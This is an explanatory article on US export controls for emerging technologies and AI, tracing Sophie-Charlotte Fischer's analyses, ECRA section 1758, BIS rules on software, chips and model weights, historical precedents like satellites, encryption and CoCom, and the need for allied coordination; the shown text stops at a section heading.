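# Sophie-Charlotte Fischer on US export controls for emerging technologies and AI

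## The 2018 law and Fischer's work on it

Export controls forbid people and companies from sending certain goods, software or knowledge abroad, or require them to get a government licence first. The modern US system dates from 1940, when Congress let the president restrict exports of military equipment. Since 2018 the government has tried to extend it to technologies, including artificial intelligence, that private firms develop mostly for civilian customers.

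Sophie-Charlotte Fischer, a political scientist, has written about that attempt since 2019. At the time, she was a doctoral candidate at ETH Zurich's Center for Security Studies and a research affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of the University of Oxford. She had previously worked with the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs and the NATO Defense College, according to a Stiftung Mercator biography.

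Most of Fischer's analysis is in four texts. *Export Controls in the Age of AI*, an August 2019 essay by Leung, Fischer and Dafoe, doubts that export controls are suited to AI. *AI Policy Levers* (2021), a report by Fischer and seven co-authors, covers the powers the US government can use to shape AI. She wrote the other two alone: *US-China "Tech Decoupling": A Swiss Perspective* (2022), a short policy paper, and *Silicon Curtain* (2023), a book chapter on Washington's search for allied support. ETH Zurich's *Sophie-Charlotte Fischer* lists 26 publications, which also include a 2018 analysis of China's AI ambitions and a 2023 study of US-China interdependence, written with Michiel Foulon and Julian Kamasa. Others cover China's space programme, French technology policy and Swiss defence.

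### How a US export control works

The legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which Congress passed as part of that year's defence authorisation law. It governs dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. ECRA has no expiry date. Its predecessor had lapsed so often that presidents used emergency powers to keep the rules in force for most of the years from 1994 to 2018, as Fergusson, Kerr and Casey (2021) explain in *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, a report for Congress.

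The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the detailed rules. It keeps a list of controlled items, the Commerce Control List, in which every entry has a number, a technical description and a reason for control. An exporter first looks for the product on this list, then checks whether its entry requires a licence for the destination country. Most products are not on the list and can be exported to most countries without a licence. They still fall under the regulations, so BIS can require a licence if the buyer or intended use raises concern.

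Where the rules require a licence, the exporter applies to BIS. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy may review the application, and if they disagree, the case can go through three committees and up to the president. In 2019, according to Fergusson and colleagues, BIS reviewed 32,993 applications for tangible items, approved about 85%, denied just over 1% and returned the rest. Only 0.4% of US exports by value needed a licence. The low denial rate somewhat overstates how open the system is, since exporters who expect a denial tend not to apply.

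If a US laboratory shows controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". The laboratory must have any licence it would need to send the technology there. About 44% of the deemed-export licences that BIS reviewed in 2019 concerned Chinese nationals. This rule is perhaps the most intrusive part of the export controls for a field that recruits as internationally as AI does.

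Two further tools restrict sales by buyer instead of by item, and the case of the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei shows how they work together. The Entity List, which BIS first published in 1997, names foreign companies and persons to whom exports need a licence. It began with suppliers to weapons-of-mass-destruction programmes and had grown to 1,644 entries by the 2020 fiscal year. After BIS added Huawei in May 2019, US suppliers needed a licence to sell it any item under the regulations, even ordinary parts that are not on the Commerce Control List. For most listed companies, BIS presumes that it will deny licence applications. Fergusson and colleagues note one exception for Huawei, which covers lightly controlled items released for work on technical standards.

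The listing left a gap because Huawei designed many of its own chips and paid TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, to produce them, and chips made in Taiwan were generally not US exports. BIS closed the gap with the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. In May 2020 it applied a version of the rule to chips that foreign plants made to Huawei's designs using US tools. In August 2020 it extended this to chips of anyone's design if Huawei was a party to the sale. TSMC depended on US tools, so it needed the US government's permission to supply Huawei from its factories in Taiwan.

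BIS could do all of this by naming a company, without anyone having to decide what an "emerging technology" is. In 2019, Fischer and her co-authors entered a dispute over a different part of the law, which requires officials to name the technology itself.

### What section 1758 requires

Section 1758 of ECRA, now section 4817 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, tells the president to set up a standing process in which Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and other agencies identify "emerging and foundational technologies". These must be "essential to the national security of the United States", and they must not already count as "critical technologies" under the existing headings of the law on foreign investment. The agencies draw on public and classified information, and they have to invite public comment. They must also take three matters into account:

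- how far foreign countries are developing the technology themselves;
- what a control might do to its development in the United States;
- how well a control would limit its spread abroad.

Once the agencies have identified a technology under section 1758, Commerce must set "appropriate controls". It has wide discretion over how strict they are, but must at least require a licence for exports to any country under a US embargo, including an arms embargo. China is under a US arms embargo, so, with some exceptions, exporting an identified technology there requires a licence.

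The law has considerable exceptions. Commerce need not require a licence when a US firm sells a finished product that it generally offers to its customers, or when it contributes to an industry standard. The State Department also has to propose each identified technology to the relevant multilateral regime, a group of countries that coordinate their export control lists. If the regime has not adopted the item after three years, US officials may decide whether national security justifies continuing the controls unilaterally.

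Congress defined neither "emerging" nor "foundational". The requirement that a technology be essential to national security does not specify how new or mature it has to be, or how narrowly officials should define it. They could consider machine learning as a whole, image recognition, or one program that recognises vehicles in satellite pictures. The three considerations do not settle this either, because they have no thresholds and the answers depend on how narrowly the technology is defined. Other countries were plainly developing machine learning in 2018, while a particular military program might have had no foreign equal. Jones (2021), in *Trading Emerging Technologies*, treats the US effort as the most advanced case of a general difficulty, which is that control systems are poorly equipped to define such technologies, let alone control them.

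The missing definition also mattered for investors. As Covington points out in *Commerce Requests Comment on Criteria for Identifying Emerging Technologies* (2018), any emerging technology that BIS controls automatically becomes a "critical technology" for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which screens foreign purchases of US firms. A broad definition would have subjected many start-ups to both export controls and investment screening. Some members of Congress later complained that the delay in defining the term had left the committee without a list.

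### The notice of November 2018

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began by asking for public comment. Its notice of November 19, 2018, *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies*, listed 14 broad categories in which it was looking for technologies to control, including biotechnology, quantum computing, hypersonics, logistics and 3D printing. At the time, export rules restricted these technologies only for embargoed countries, state sponsors of terrorism, and certain end uses and end users.

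BIS gave 11 examples of "artificial intelligence and machine learning technology": neural networks and deep learning, genetic algorithms, reinforcement learning, computer vision, expert systems, speech processing, natural language processing, planning, audio and video manipulation such as deepfakes, AI cloud technologies, and AI chipsets. In brackets it also mentioned machine translation, game playing and teaching systems. Together these cover nearly the whole field. BIS presented the categories as areas in which to look for technologies to control, not as a draft control, and said it did not want to extend controls to "fundamental research", which the regulations exempt. But companies could not tell from the notice which of their products might be controlled.

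BIS also asked open-ended questions about how to define emerging technologies, which criteria to use to identify those that matter for security, how developed they were in the United States and elsewhere, and how controls would affect US leadership. It asked whether to treat emerging and foundational technologies as separate types, and promised a second notice on foundational technologies. After requests for more time, BIS moved the deadline from December 19, 2018, to January 10, 2019. Leung and colleagues counted 245 comments.

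Support for broad controls came mainly from Congress and from officials concerned with China. Edward Royce, then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said during the drafting of ECRA that it would close gaps through which AI and advanced semiconductors could reach Beijing. In spring 2019 Senator Josh Hawley introduced the China Technology Transfer Control Act, which would have made it harder to export major emerging technologies to China. Supporters reasoned that China takes Western technology aggressively and puts civilian technology to military use as a matter of state policy. Christopher Ford, a former assistant secretary of state, described that policy in 2020 as a significant threat and a continuing challenge for anyone who holds cutting-edge technology and deals with Chinese firms. If he is right, checking that a Chinese buyer is civilian offers little protection, and controls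 on whole technologies look more reasonable.

Companies and researchers were mostly sceptical of controls. Industry groups urged BIS to keep any controls narrow. Jack Clark, then head of policy at the AI laboratory OpenAI, told the press that the number of cases in which exports could be controlled well enough was "very, very, very small" and the chance of error large. The same report, *Curbs on A.I. Exports?*, also describes a wider fear among technologists that barriers would help AI industries abroad, especially China's, compete with American ones. Leung and colleagues shared much of this scepticism, for reasons that depend on which parts of AI a government can physically restrict.

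The two camps were partly answering different questions. One asked whether China's access to US technology was dangerous, and the other asked whether a US licence requirement would do much to prevent it. Access could be dangerous even if a licence requirement would do little to stop it, and the statute's three considerations require officials to address both questions.

### What BIS controlled

By autumn 2019, press reports suggested that BIS had accepted the industry's argument and would control specific items instead of whole categories. The first new control specific to AI supports those reports, since it covers only one kind of program. On January 6, 2020, *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2020) imposed a licence requirement on software for training deep convolutional neural networks, a type of model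 widely used to recognise images, to analyse geospatial imagery such as satellite pictures. The requirement applied to every destination except Canada.

The entry covered a program only if it had all four of these features: it gives the user a graphical interface for marking objects, such as vehicles or houses, in the imagery; it evens out the scale, colour and rotation of the marked samples; it trains the network on them; and it uses the trained network to find further objects by matching their rotational pattern. BIS had narrowed "computer vision", the term in the notice, to something like a single product type.

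The control was strict within that type. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2020) warned companies that, under the deemed-export rule, they needed a licence to give foreign employees access to the technology, unless those employees were Canadians, green-card holders, or certain refugees and people with asylum.

The control was also temporary. BIS had put the item in a holding class, which is for items it wants to control before it has found them a permanent entry. A listing in this class lasts one year, and BIS can extend it twice if the government has proposed the item to a multilateral regime. The government had proposed it to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary body of 42 countries that agrees on lists of arms and dual-use goods. Wassenaar did not formally meet in 2020 because of the pandemic, and its shortened talks in 2021 left too little time for the proposal, according to BIS's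 *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022), which extended the control to January 6, 2023. A longer extension would have required a published finding by the under secretary in charge. In November 2025, the table of temporary controls on BIS's website still gave that date and showed no later extension, so the control appears to have expired after three years.

It is unclear whether this was a section 1758 control. Akin Gump's *BIS Publishes New 0Y521 Control on Certain Machine Learning* (2020) classed it as a temporary holding measure outside the standards that ECRA sets for emerging technologies. The 2020 rule relies on the procedure for the holding class and does not cite section 1758, but the 2022 extension does. Fergusson and colleagues count it among the emerging technologies that BIS had controlled.

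Most of the other items they counted up to June 2021 came from lists the United States had agreed with other countries. They include software for designing the masks used in the most advanced chip-making, technology for finishing wafers at the 5-nanometre generation, certain encryption algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers, digital forensics tools, sub-orbital craft, and rigid-walled chambers for growing biological agents. Two of these relate to making AI chips, and none is AI software.

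BIS moved even more slowly on foundational technologies. It did not publish the promised second notice until August 2020, when it again asked for help with the definition. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, then criticised the Commerce Department for holding two rounds of comments and taking no further action, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Emerging and Foundational Technologies Still Not in Place*. In May 2022, in a proposed rule on marine toxins, BIS dropped the distinction between emerging and foundational technologies and said it would call any technology it identified a "Section 1758 technology". That August it applied the label to four items: two semiconductor materials, design software for a new kind of transistor, and a technology for more efficient engines. BIS no longer had to settle which term applied, but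 it still had to decide, item by item, what was essential to national security.

The US has since controlled AI mainly through hardware, beginning with the chip rules of October 2022, and how far the law covers AI software is still debated. Cremean (2026) argues in *AI Export Controls* that ECRA does cover commercial AI, but that regulators have to balance its less conventional uses against what is practical. SIPRI's *Regulating Transfers of AI Algorithms, Training Data and Models* finds it open to interpretation whether the common multilateral standards apply to algorithms, training data and models. Congress has meanwhile turned to more specific bills. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a group of them in April 2026, according to WiredGov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). The Chip Security Act, also before Congress, would require companies to verify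 that AI chips stay where the government has authorised them.

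## Which parts of AI can be controlled

Leung and colleagues had partly anticipated the turn to hardware. In 2019 they expected export controls on AI to do little good, with the notable exception of controls on the means of making AI chips.

They reached this view by applying, in effect, three tests. The first is whether the countries imposing a control supply enough of an item that withholding it would make it noticeably scarcer abroad. The second is whether the control is practical to enforce, since customs officers can stop a large, tangible object that leaves through a few ports much more easily than a file. The third is how much the control would harm the country that imposes it, since it can hurt that country's companies and researchers. These tests resemble the three factors that ECRA requires officials to consider. Cremean (2026) applies ECRA's factors to AI and concludes that controls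 bring marginal benefits at best and may be counterproductive.

According to Leung and colleagues, the United States could pass such tests early in the Cold War. American firms led the world in products such as radar equipment and aero-engines, and depended on government investment. By 2019 the leading AI companies were multinationals that funded research from their worldwide revenue, and the government needed their cooperation.

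### Software and people

Export controls on algorithms and software would give the United States little leverage, because it had a clear monopoly on few components of AI. They would also be hard to put into practice, because a program can be carried on a thumb drive or sent over the internet.

AI software is also hard to control because its owners often want it to spread. In *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, Flynn (2020) points out that US companies publish their general-purpose AI libraries for commercial reasons. Outside developers improve the code for free, and new employees arrive already knowing how to use it. Because these companies give the software away, they lack the motive to fight piracy that sellers of expensive software have, so the government would have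 to enforce a control without their help.

Flynn viewed programs trained for one purpose, such as surveillance, differently from general libraries. Their owners charge for them and guard them, and existing rules already covered many of the dangerous ones. Flynn compared the libraries to a machine shop and the trained programs to tools made in it, each good for one narrow task. That was a fair description in early 2020, but it did not account for trained models that can do many things.

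Much of the knowledge in AI is in people's heads, such as how to combine software and hardware into a working product. To control it, a government has to restrict who may enter the country and what they may work on. Leung and colleagues saw US policy moving that way, with tighter visa rules for Chinese students and the proposed Protect Our Universities Act. They objected that more than half of the top AI talent working in the United States was foreign, and that the largest group came from China. If these researchers left or never came, the controls could strengthen the countries they were aimed at.

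This is mostly a problem of trade-offs, though the essay treats it as one of practicality. A government can refuse a visa, and doing so may work in some cases. Fischer, Leung and colleagues (2021) accept in *AI Policy Levers* that vetting visa applicants might prevent some espionage and limit the spread of know-how, which is unusually important in semiconductors. Taiwan built its chip industry with the help of people with PhDs from US universities, and China later hired more than 3,000 semiconductor engineers from Taiwan. However, most large-scale transfers of data and intellectual property happen through cyber breaches, investments and acquisitions, which visa rules don't cover.

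### Chip-making equipment

The equipment for making advanced chips is a much better candidate for control. Leung and colleagues said only that a small number of democracies, including the United States, still had an edge in it. Flynn put US firms' share of the world market at 47%, Japanese firms' at 30% and Dutch firms' at 17%, with South Korean and German firms each below 3%. A single firm made the most demanding machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon and are hard to copy or smuggle. It produced a few dozen a year at $116 million each and could not keep up with orders.

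The US share is also too small for Washington to do this alone. The essay's exception covers the "expertise" for designing and producing chips as well as the equipment, and controlling expertise again raises the problem of controlling people.

Neither text estimates what strict equipment controls would cost US manufacturers. Flynn noted that the controls of the time had not led China to replace much foreign equipment with its own. But those controls were mild, since officials usually granted licences for machines a generation or two behind the best. Strict controls would give China much more reason to build its own machines.

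Flynn went further than Leung and colleagues on which controls should come first. He argued that if the United States restricted AI chips but kept selling the machines that make them, China would build up its own chip industry. His example was the Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer. After export controls stopped Intel from supplying its Xeon processors, China used a locally designed processor, possibly made with imported equipment, and the machine was the world's fastest for two years. Intel lost hundreds of millions of dollars in sales, and Chinese chip designers gained the income and experience.

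Leung and colleagues thanked Flynn for comments on their essay, and Flynn thanked Leung for help with the brief. They did not reach the same conclusion independently, so the agreement between the two texts is weaker support than it looks.

### The satellite case

For the cost test, Leung and colleagues relied on history, mainly that of communications satellites. The Strom Thurmond Act, a defence law, put these satellites and their components on the Munitions List, which the State Department administers under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Congress acted after two Chinese rockets carrying US-built satellites had failed. The satellites' manufacturers, Hughes and Loral, had allegedly helped to find the causes, and this raised fears that China's missile programme would benefit. According to the essay, the law contributed to a fall in the US share of the world market for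 satellite components from 90% in 1995 to 56% in 1999.

The dates do not support this. Congress passed the law in 1998, but satellites did not move to the Munitions List until March 15, 1999, so the new rule covered less than ten months of the period. If the figures measure revenue, the law can explain almost none of the fall, because manufacturers record a satellite's revenue in the year it launches, typically two or three years after the order. Hoffner (2020) adds in *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* that satellites had also been under munitions rules from 1976 until 1996. US manufacturers had therefore built up their dominance under similar rules.

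Other figures are more useful for the argument because they run past 1999. Mowry's trade-magazine column *Common Ground* (2000) counted new contracts. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007) used revenue and launches, and The Space Review's *The effects of export control on the space industry* compared average shares before and after the change.

| Source | What it counts | Earlier US share | Later US share |
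|---|---|---|---|
| Leung and colleagues | Satellite components | 90% (1995) | 56% (1999) |
| Mowry | Contracts for commercial geostationary satellites | 75% (1995–1999) | 38% (first seven months of 2000) |
| Air Force Research Laboratory | Satellite manufacturing revenue | 63% (1996–1998) | 42% (2002–2006) |
| Air Force Research Laboratory | Launched commercial communications satellites in geosynchronous orbit | 72% (1994–1998) | 62% (2002–2006) |
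| The Space Review | Commercial satellite manufacturing | 83% (before 1999) | 50% (after 1999) |

All of these series fall, though by very different amounts. Mowry's matches the timing best, because new contracts reflect a rule at once, but seven months is a short period in a business with few orders. The revenue series has the lag problem again, because the US share was already down to 52% in 1999–2001, and most of the satellites launched in those years must have been ordered before the law took effect.

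The later part of the decline coincided with the collapse of the telecommunications boom, when the US satellite operators Iridium and Globalstar went bankrupt. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says*, the State Department also blamed stronger competition and technical faults. The US share recovered to 69% in 2013, while satellites were still on the Munitions List, which is Hoffner's strongest evidence against the usual view that export controls caused the decline.

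Still, the law did some damage. The Space Review describes how Arabsat and Telesat Canada gave orders to the European manufacturer Astrium because they feared delays or were tired of the paperwork. Companies told the Air Force team that ITAR had cost them $2.35 billion in foreign sales from 2003 to 2006, equal to about 17% of what they did sell abroad. The government denied fewer than 1% of ITAR licence applications in those years, so most of the reported loss came from waiting for licences. Companies that want lighter rules have a reason to report large losses, but it is believable that delays drive customers away, and the same would apply to an AI company whose customers can buy elsewhere.

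The essay uses satellites only to show the costs of export controls. *Decoupling in Strategic Technologies*, a 2022 CSET study by Hwang and Weinstein, finds that the controls also held rivals back for a time. They made access harder but did not prevent it, and they became less effective as the technology became common. They worked best while the supply chain was concentrated in a few places. This is good support for the exception that Leung and colleagues made for chip-making, and it suggests that their account of satellites left out a benefit. Hwang and Weinstein still consider the tactic fundamentally limited when applied to AI.

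### The cryptography case

Leung and colleagues also cite the controls on encryption, which they say failed to stop its spread and cost US companies hundreds of millions of dollars in sales. The timing fits here, since the controls date from the 1970s and the losses from the 1990s. The case study in *AI Policy Levers* a little more cautiously attributes the sales figure to studies published while the industry was campaigning against the rules.

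US companies could sell strong encryption at home but needed government approval to export it. They rarely got approval, so they sold weaker versions abroad. In 1996 the National Research Council found that the controls had also reduced the supply of strong encryption inside the United States, because many companies developed only one product line, weak enough to export.

Strong encryption spread despite the controls. In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy, an open-source email encryption program. Federal authorities opened a criminal investigation in 1993 and dropped it in 1996. Steve Walker, a former official of the National Security Agency (NSA), told a congressional hearing in 1993 that encryption products were widespread outside the United States and that the controls were only crippling American exporters. US allies gave little help. CoCom, the body that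 had coordinated their controls against the Soviet bloc, decided in 1991 to allow exports of mass-market encryption software. The White House relaxed the US rules substantially in 1998 and 2000.

The encryption controls did, however, keep the encryption in many American products weak for years, and the NSA used the licensing process to press manufacturers into weakening their designs. If intelligence agencies mainly wanted ordinary foreign users to have poor encryption, the policy partly succeeded, but it failed against anyone prepared to look for a better product. A licence requirement for AI software might likewise slow down ordinary commercial users more than a determined military programme.

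The case also shows a legal obstacle that the three tests leave out. Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption algorithm, sued in 1995 for the right to publish it. A district court and a federal appeals court both agreed that the export rules violated the First Amendment. A broad control on publishing AI research or code would be open to the same challenge.

Opponents of chip controls still cite satellites and encryption as precedents. CEPA's *H200 A Perspective on Export Control Failures*, a comment on sales of an advanced Nvidia chip, argues that in both cases the United States gave up a lead "without affecting opponent capabilities". Hwang and Weinstein's findings on satellites contradict this.

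### The alternative to controls

Leung and colleagues wanted the US government to put most of its effort into strengthening American AI. They proposed better science and mathematics teaching in schools and universities, and an immigration policy that would attract foreign researchers and keep foreign students after they graduate. They noted that a US work visa took several months on average, compared with two weeks in Canada. They also wanted the United States to offer other countries a persuasive vision for AI, invest in international governance and work closely with allies. They thought some cooperation with China, on AI safety research and technical standards, might be necessary.

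This programme only partly answers the case for controls. Supporters of controls wanted to deny China Western technology and force it to develop its own. Better schools would take many years to produce researchers and would not deny China any technology. Easier immigration could even undermine the supporters' aim, because *AI Policy Levers* lists espionage as a possible downside of expanding visas.

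The essay's best reply is that the American lead depended on foreign researchers and foreign markets, so a broad control would sacrifice more than it protected. Leung and colleagues also feared that a technological race would split the world into hostile economic blocs and make it harder to cooperate on problems such as climate change. These are good reasons against broad controls, but they are much weaker against a narrow control on an item that China cannot get elsewhere. Leung and colleagues did allow that export controls could be a niche tool.

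### The 2021 report

Fischer and colleagues wrote *AI Policy Levers* as a guide for researchers, covering ten powers the US government already had, from research funding to the secrecy law for nuclear weapons. They asked how likely the government was to use each one on AI for national security. They made no recommendations and did not try to judge overall whether using these powers would be good.

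They identified two motives for export controls: to undermine a rival's ability to use AI for national security, and to weaken its AI and chip industries. The second motive is much broader than keeping particular items from an army, and it would justify controls on ordinary commercial technology.

The decision-makers include the president, the Trade Representative, the Departments of State, Commerce, Defense, Energy and the Treasury, and the member states of the Wassenaar Arrangement. The controls harm US companies that lose exports and foreign researchers in the United States, whose work the deemed-export rule can restrict. Fischer and colleagues also warn of retaliation and lost trust abroad. They quote the National Security Commission on AI, which wanted more controls but admitted that policymakers faced a difficult choice between protecting too little and too much.

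Their rating was "Already in use. Further use likely." Only research funding and restrictions on foreign investment received the same rating. The forecast was sound, and there was much room for further use. In March 2021 the United States applied its strictest chip controls to field-programmable gate arrays, which users can rewire after manufacture, and only minimal ones to graphics processors, on which developers train most large AI models. Advanced graphics processors became a main target of the October 2022 rules.

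### The control on model weights

In January 2025 the government did try to control an intangible part of AI, model weights, which are the numbers that a model learns in training and that are needed to run it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) presented this control as part of what became known as the AI Diffusion Rule, which also included new controls on chips. The control on weights applied only to certain advanced "closed-weight" models, whose developers do not publish the weights.

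The weights of a closed model differ from the software that Leung and colleagues had in mind. Anyone who obtains them can still copy them anywhere, but a company that has spent heavily on training the model wants to keep them secret, as Flynn had observed of specialised programs, so the government could expect it to cooperate. The test of leverage is harder to meet, because a control on closed models can only deny a rival the advantage those models have over the best ones it can download for free or train itself.

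The control on weights was never tested in practice. The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, but companies did not have to comply until May 15, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025). That May, under the Trump administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would rescind the rule. It formally did so only in November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026), which confirms that the government had never enforced the rule. The withdrawal therefore doesn't show that controls on weights fail.

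The 2026 rule covers another intangible, computing power rented over the internet. A Chinese company can train a model on advanced chips in a third country without any chip entering China. Since November 19, 2026, exporters have needed a licence to supply such chips to overseas data centres that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that these include companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those places. Data centres and chip exporters have to investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers.

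The licence requirement applies to a physical object, though it is meant to limit a service. Controlling an object is more practical than controlling files, but the requirement depends on data centres abroad knowing their customers and reporting them honestly. BIS mentioned no replacement for the control on model weights in the summary it published with the rule.

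## Why US controls depend on allies

Even for chip-making equipment, the best candidate for export controls, the US market share is too small for Washington to cut China off alone. *Silicon Curtain* (Fischer, 2023) considers what happens if Washington restricts such products without its allies.

Chinese buyers who lose an American supplier turn to a Dutch or Japanese one, so China still gets its equipment. The new supplier gains sales and a reason to develop products that until then came mostly from American firms. The American firms lose revenue they would have spent on research. If this goes on long enough, the control erodes the American lead it was supposed to protect.

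Washington can respond by claiming jurisdiction over the foreign products, as it did with the chips TSMC made for Huawei. Fischer warns that allied governments and companies may then deliberately buy fewer American parts, which would leave fewer products under US jurisdiction.

Fischer accepts that the first Trump administration achieved some of its goals by acting alone. She claims only that controls without allies are unlikely to work "in the long run", and doesn't say how long that is, so a control that still works after a few years does not refute her. After the chip controls of October 2022, a US official similarly told Reuters that the controls would lose effectiveness over time unless other countries joined, according to *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a report by Gregory Allen and Isaac Goldston of the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

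### What made CoCom work

The United States last ran a large system of allied controls during the Cold War. That system, CoCom, began in 1949–1950 and eventually had 17 members, including Japan and most of NATO. They met in Paris to agree on lists of technology to keep from the Soviet bloc.

Fischer describes unusually good conditions for export controls during the Cold War. Companies made most products within one country, and by one estimate 70% of the world's cutting-edge technology in the 1970s came from US companies and government agencies. After the Second World War, the allies depended on American economic and military aid, and they largely shared the US view of the Soviet Union. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Lind and Mastanduno's 2025 study of CoCom in the Texas National Security Review, adds that trade with the Warsaw Pact never exceeded 10% of CoCom members' total trade. China, by contrast,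 is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

Even under these conditions, the members disagreed. West Germany and Britain wanted more trade with the East. A separate committee for China, with stricter rules, lasted only from 1952 to 1957 because Britain, France and the United States could not agree on how strict to be.

Technology also reached the Soviet Union despite CoCom. By the early 1980s, about a thousand KGB agents were collecting foreign technology. Members could ask for exceptions to the lists, and during the détente of the 1970s they obtained thousands a year. The Nixon administration used one to let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviets machines for making precision ball bearings. The sale probably improved the guidance of Soviet missiles.

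The best-known violation came to light in 1987, when US analysts found that Soviet submarines had much quieter propellers. Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold the Soviets the computer-controlled milling machines used to make the propellers. Toshiba had turned down Soviet requests until it learned that French firms were selling similar equipment. The mechanism Fischer describes applied even inside an organised alliance, where a company that obeyed the rules saw a competitor take the business.

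It is hard to tell how much CoCom achieved. Lind and Mastanduno think it plausibly delayed the Soviet military, but they attribute most of the Soviet lag to central planning, because Soviet factories struggled to absorb even the technology they obtained. If they are right, controls as well coordinated as CoCom's would hold China back less than they did the Soviet Union. Allied support could then be necessary, as Fischer argues, but not sufficient.

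### Wassenaar and the search for a successor

CoCom dissolved in 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it two years later. Fischer gives several reasons why Wassenaar cannot work against China. Its members decide by consensus, and they include Russia, which has close ties to Beijing. Wassenaar also cannot enforce its members' decisions. Taiwan and Singapore, which have important technology industries, are not members.

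The Wassenaar Arrangement's rules are also much weaker than CoCom's. Under its founding document, the arrangement will not target any state or group of states, and CSIS estimates that adding a new item to the control list can take up to three years. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out that CoCom had a "no undercut" rule, while a Wassenaar member may approve a sale that another member has refused. The list includes the most advanced chip-making machines, but no member has to withhold them from China.

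Russia has since obstructed the Wassenaar Arrangement, much as Fischer's argument suggests it would. According to SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, which covers 2025, a Russian veto blocked several additions to the control list. A growing number of states and the EU then adopted controls on the blocked items on their own. US and allied officials had already discussed a coalition without Russia, which WorldECR (2024) calls "Wassenaar minus one".

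The Wassenaar Arrangement still functions for less contentious work. In December 2025 its members updated their guidelines for companies' compliance programmes, and South Korea took over the chair for 2026. In September 2026 the European Commission added some advanced computing chips, and equipment for making and inspecting the masks used in advanced chip-making, to the EU's control list. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports that the update combined decisions the regimes had taken in 2025 with further commitments that EU members had accepted within Wassenaar. Wassenaar's experts can still draft controls for willing governments to adopt, which is more than Fischer's account suggests. But an entry on the EU list only requires exporters to apply for authorisation, and governments can still grant it for exports to China.

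Fischer also discusses three possible substitutes. In 2022, export control specialists Emily Weinstein and Kevin Wolf proposed a new CoCom, with a core group of "techno-democracies" that would respond to China's economic ambitions and its use of civilian technology for the military. A Senate bill had suggested exploring something similar for the United States and the EU. Neither proposal had produced results by early 2023.

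Lind and Mastanduno think Washington should drop the idea of a formal body because it would force countries to choose publicly between the United States and China. Some, perhaps South Korea, might decline to join, and Washington would then have to penalise countries it wanted as members. Wolf and Weinstein also want the body to act on human rights and economic security, but Lind and Mastanduno expect agreement to weaken as controls move away from military technology.

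The EU-US Trade and Technology Council, which first met in 2021, had a working group on export controls, but EU members were reluctant to use it against China. The Chip 4 Alliance, which the US proposed to Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, stalled because its prospective members feared Chinese retaliation and their industries objected.

The council was much more useful against Russia. On February 24, 2022, the day of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Steiner (2022) published an interview with Fischer on what technology sanctions could achieve. That evening President Biden announced an embargo on semiconductors for Russia, covering any chip developed with American technology (Barrett 2022, *Russia buys 70% of its chips from China*). The EU and other allies imposed coordinated controls. A year later DGAP (2023), a German foreign policy institute, found that Russia could no longer get high-end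 chips, though evasion networks remained.

These controls show that allies can act together quickly without a new CoCom when they agree on the threat. Fischer doubts that they could do the same against China, because their economies depend on it far more. She thinks they might if China invaded Taiwan or supplied Russia with weapons. Such cooperation also depends on who governs in Washington. SIPRI finds that Western arms embargoes on Russia became less coordinated in 2025 because US policy had changed.

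### The October 2022 controls

The Biden administration had no suitable forum and was in a hurry, so it acted first and asked its allies afterwards. On October 7, 2022, BIS restricted exports of high-end AI chips to any buyer in China. It had previously blocked sales to customers openly tied to the Chinese military, but shell companies had evaded those restrictions.

The same rules also covered chip production. Exporters needed a licence for any equipment or parts, even otherwise uncontrolled ones, that would help a Chinese plant make advanced chips. For logic chips, which do the computing, "advanced" meant the 16-nanometre generation or better. US citizens and companies also needed a licence to support such production in any way, even if no American product was involved.

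Fischer thinks these rules reflect a change of aim. Earlier administrations had tried to keep China a couple of generations behind, but Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, wanted "as large of a lead as possible". Fischer reads this as an attempt to freeze China's progress in certain technologies.

Making advanced chips takes more than 50 types of equipment, and the American firms Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA make many of them. But the most advanced machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, come only from ASML, a Dutch company. The Dutch government had already stopped ASML from selling these to China after pressure from the first Trump administration. China could still buy ASML's next-best machines, which use deep ultraviolet light.

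Japan mattered partly because it also had firms in lithography, as this printing step is called. Another reason Fischer gives is that Dutch and Japanese firms could move into the types of equipment that American companies had dominated. Tokyo Electron, Japan's leading equipment maker, already competed with American companies in some of them. It earned about a quarter of its revenue in China, so it had a strong interest in staying there.

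### The Dutch and Japanese response

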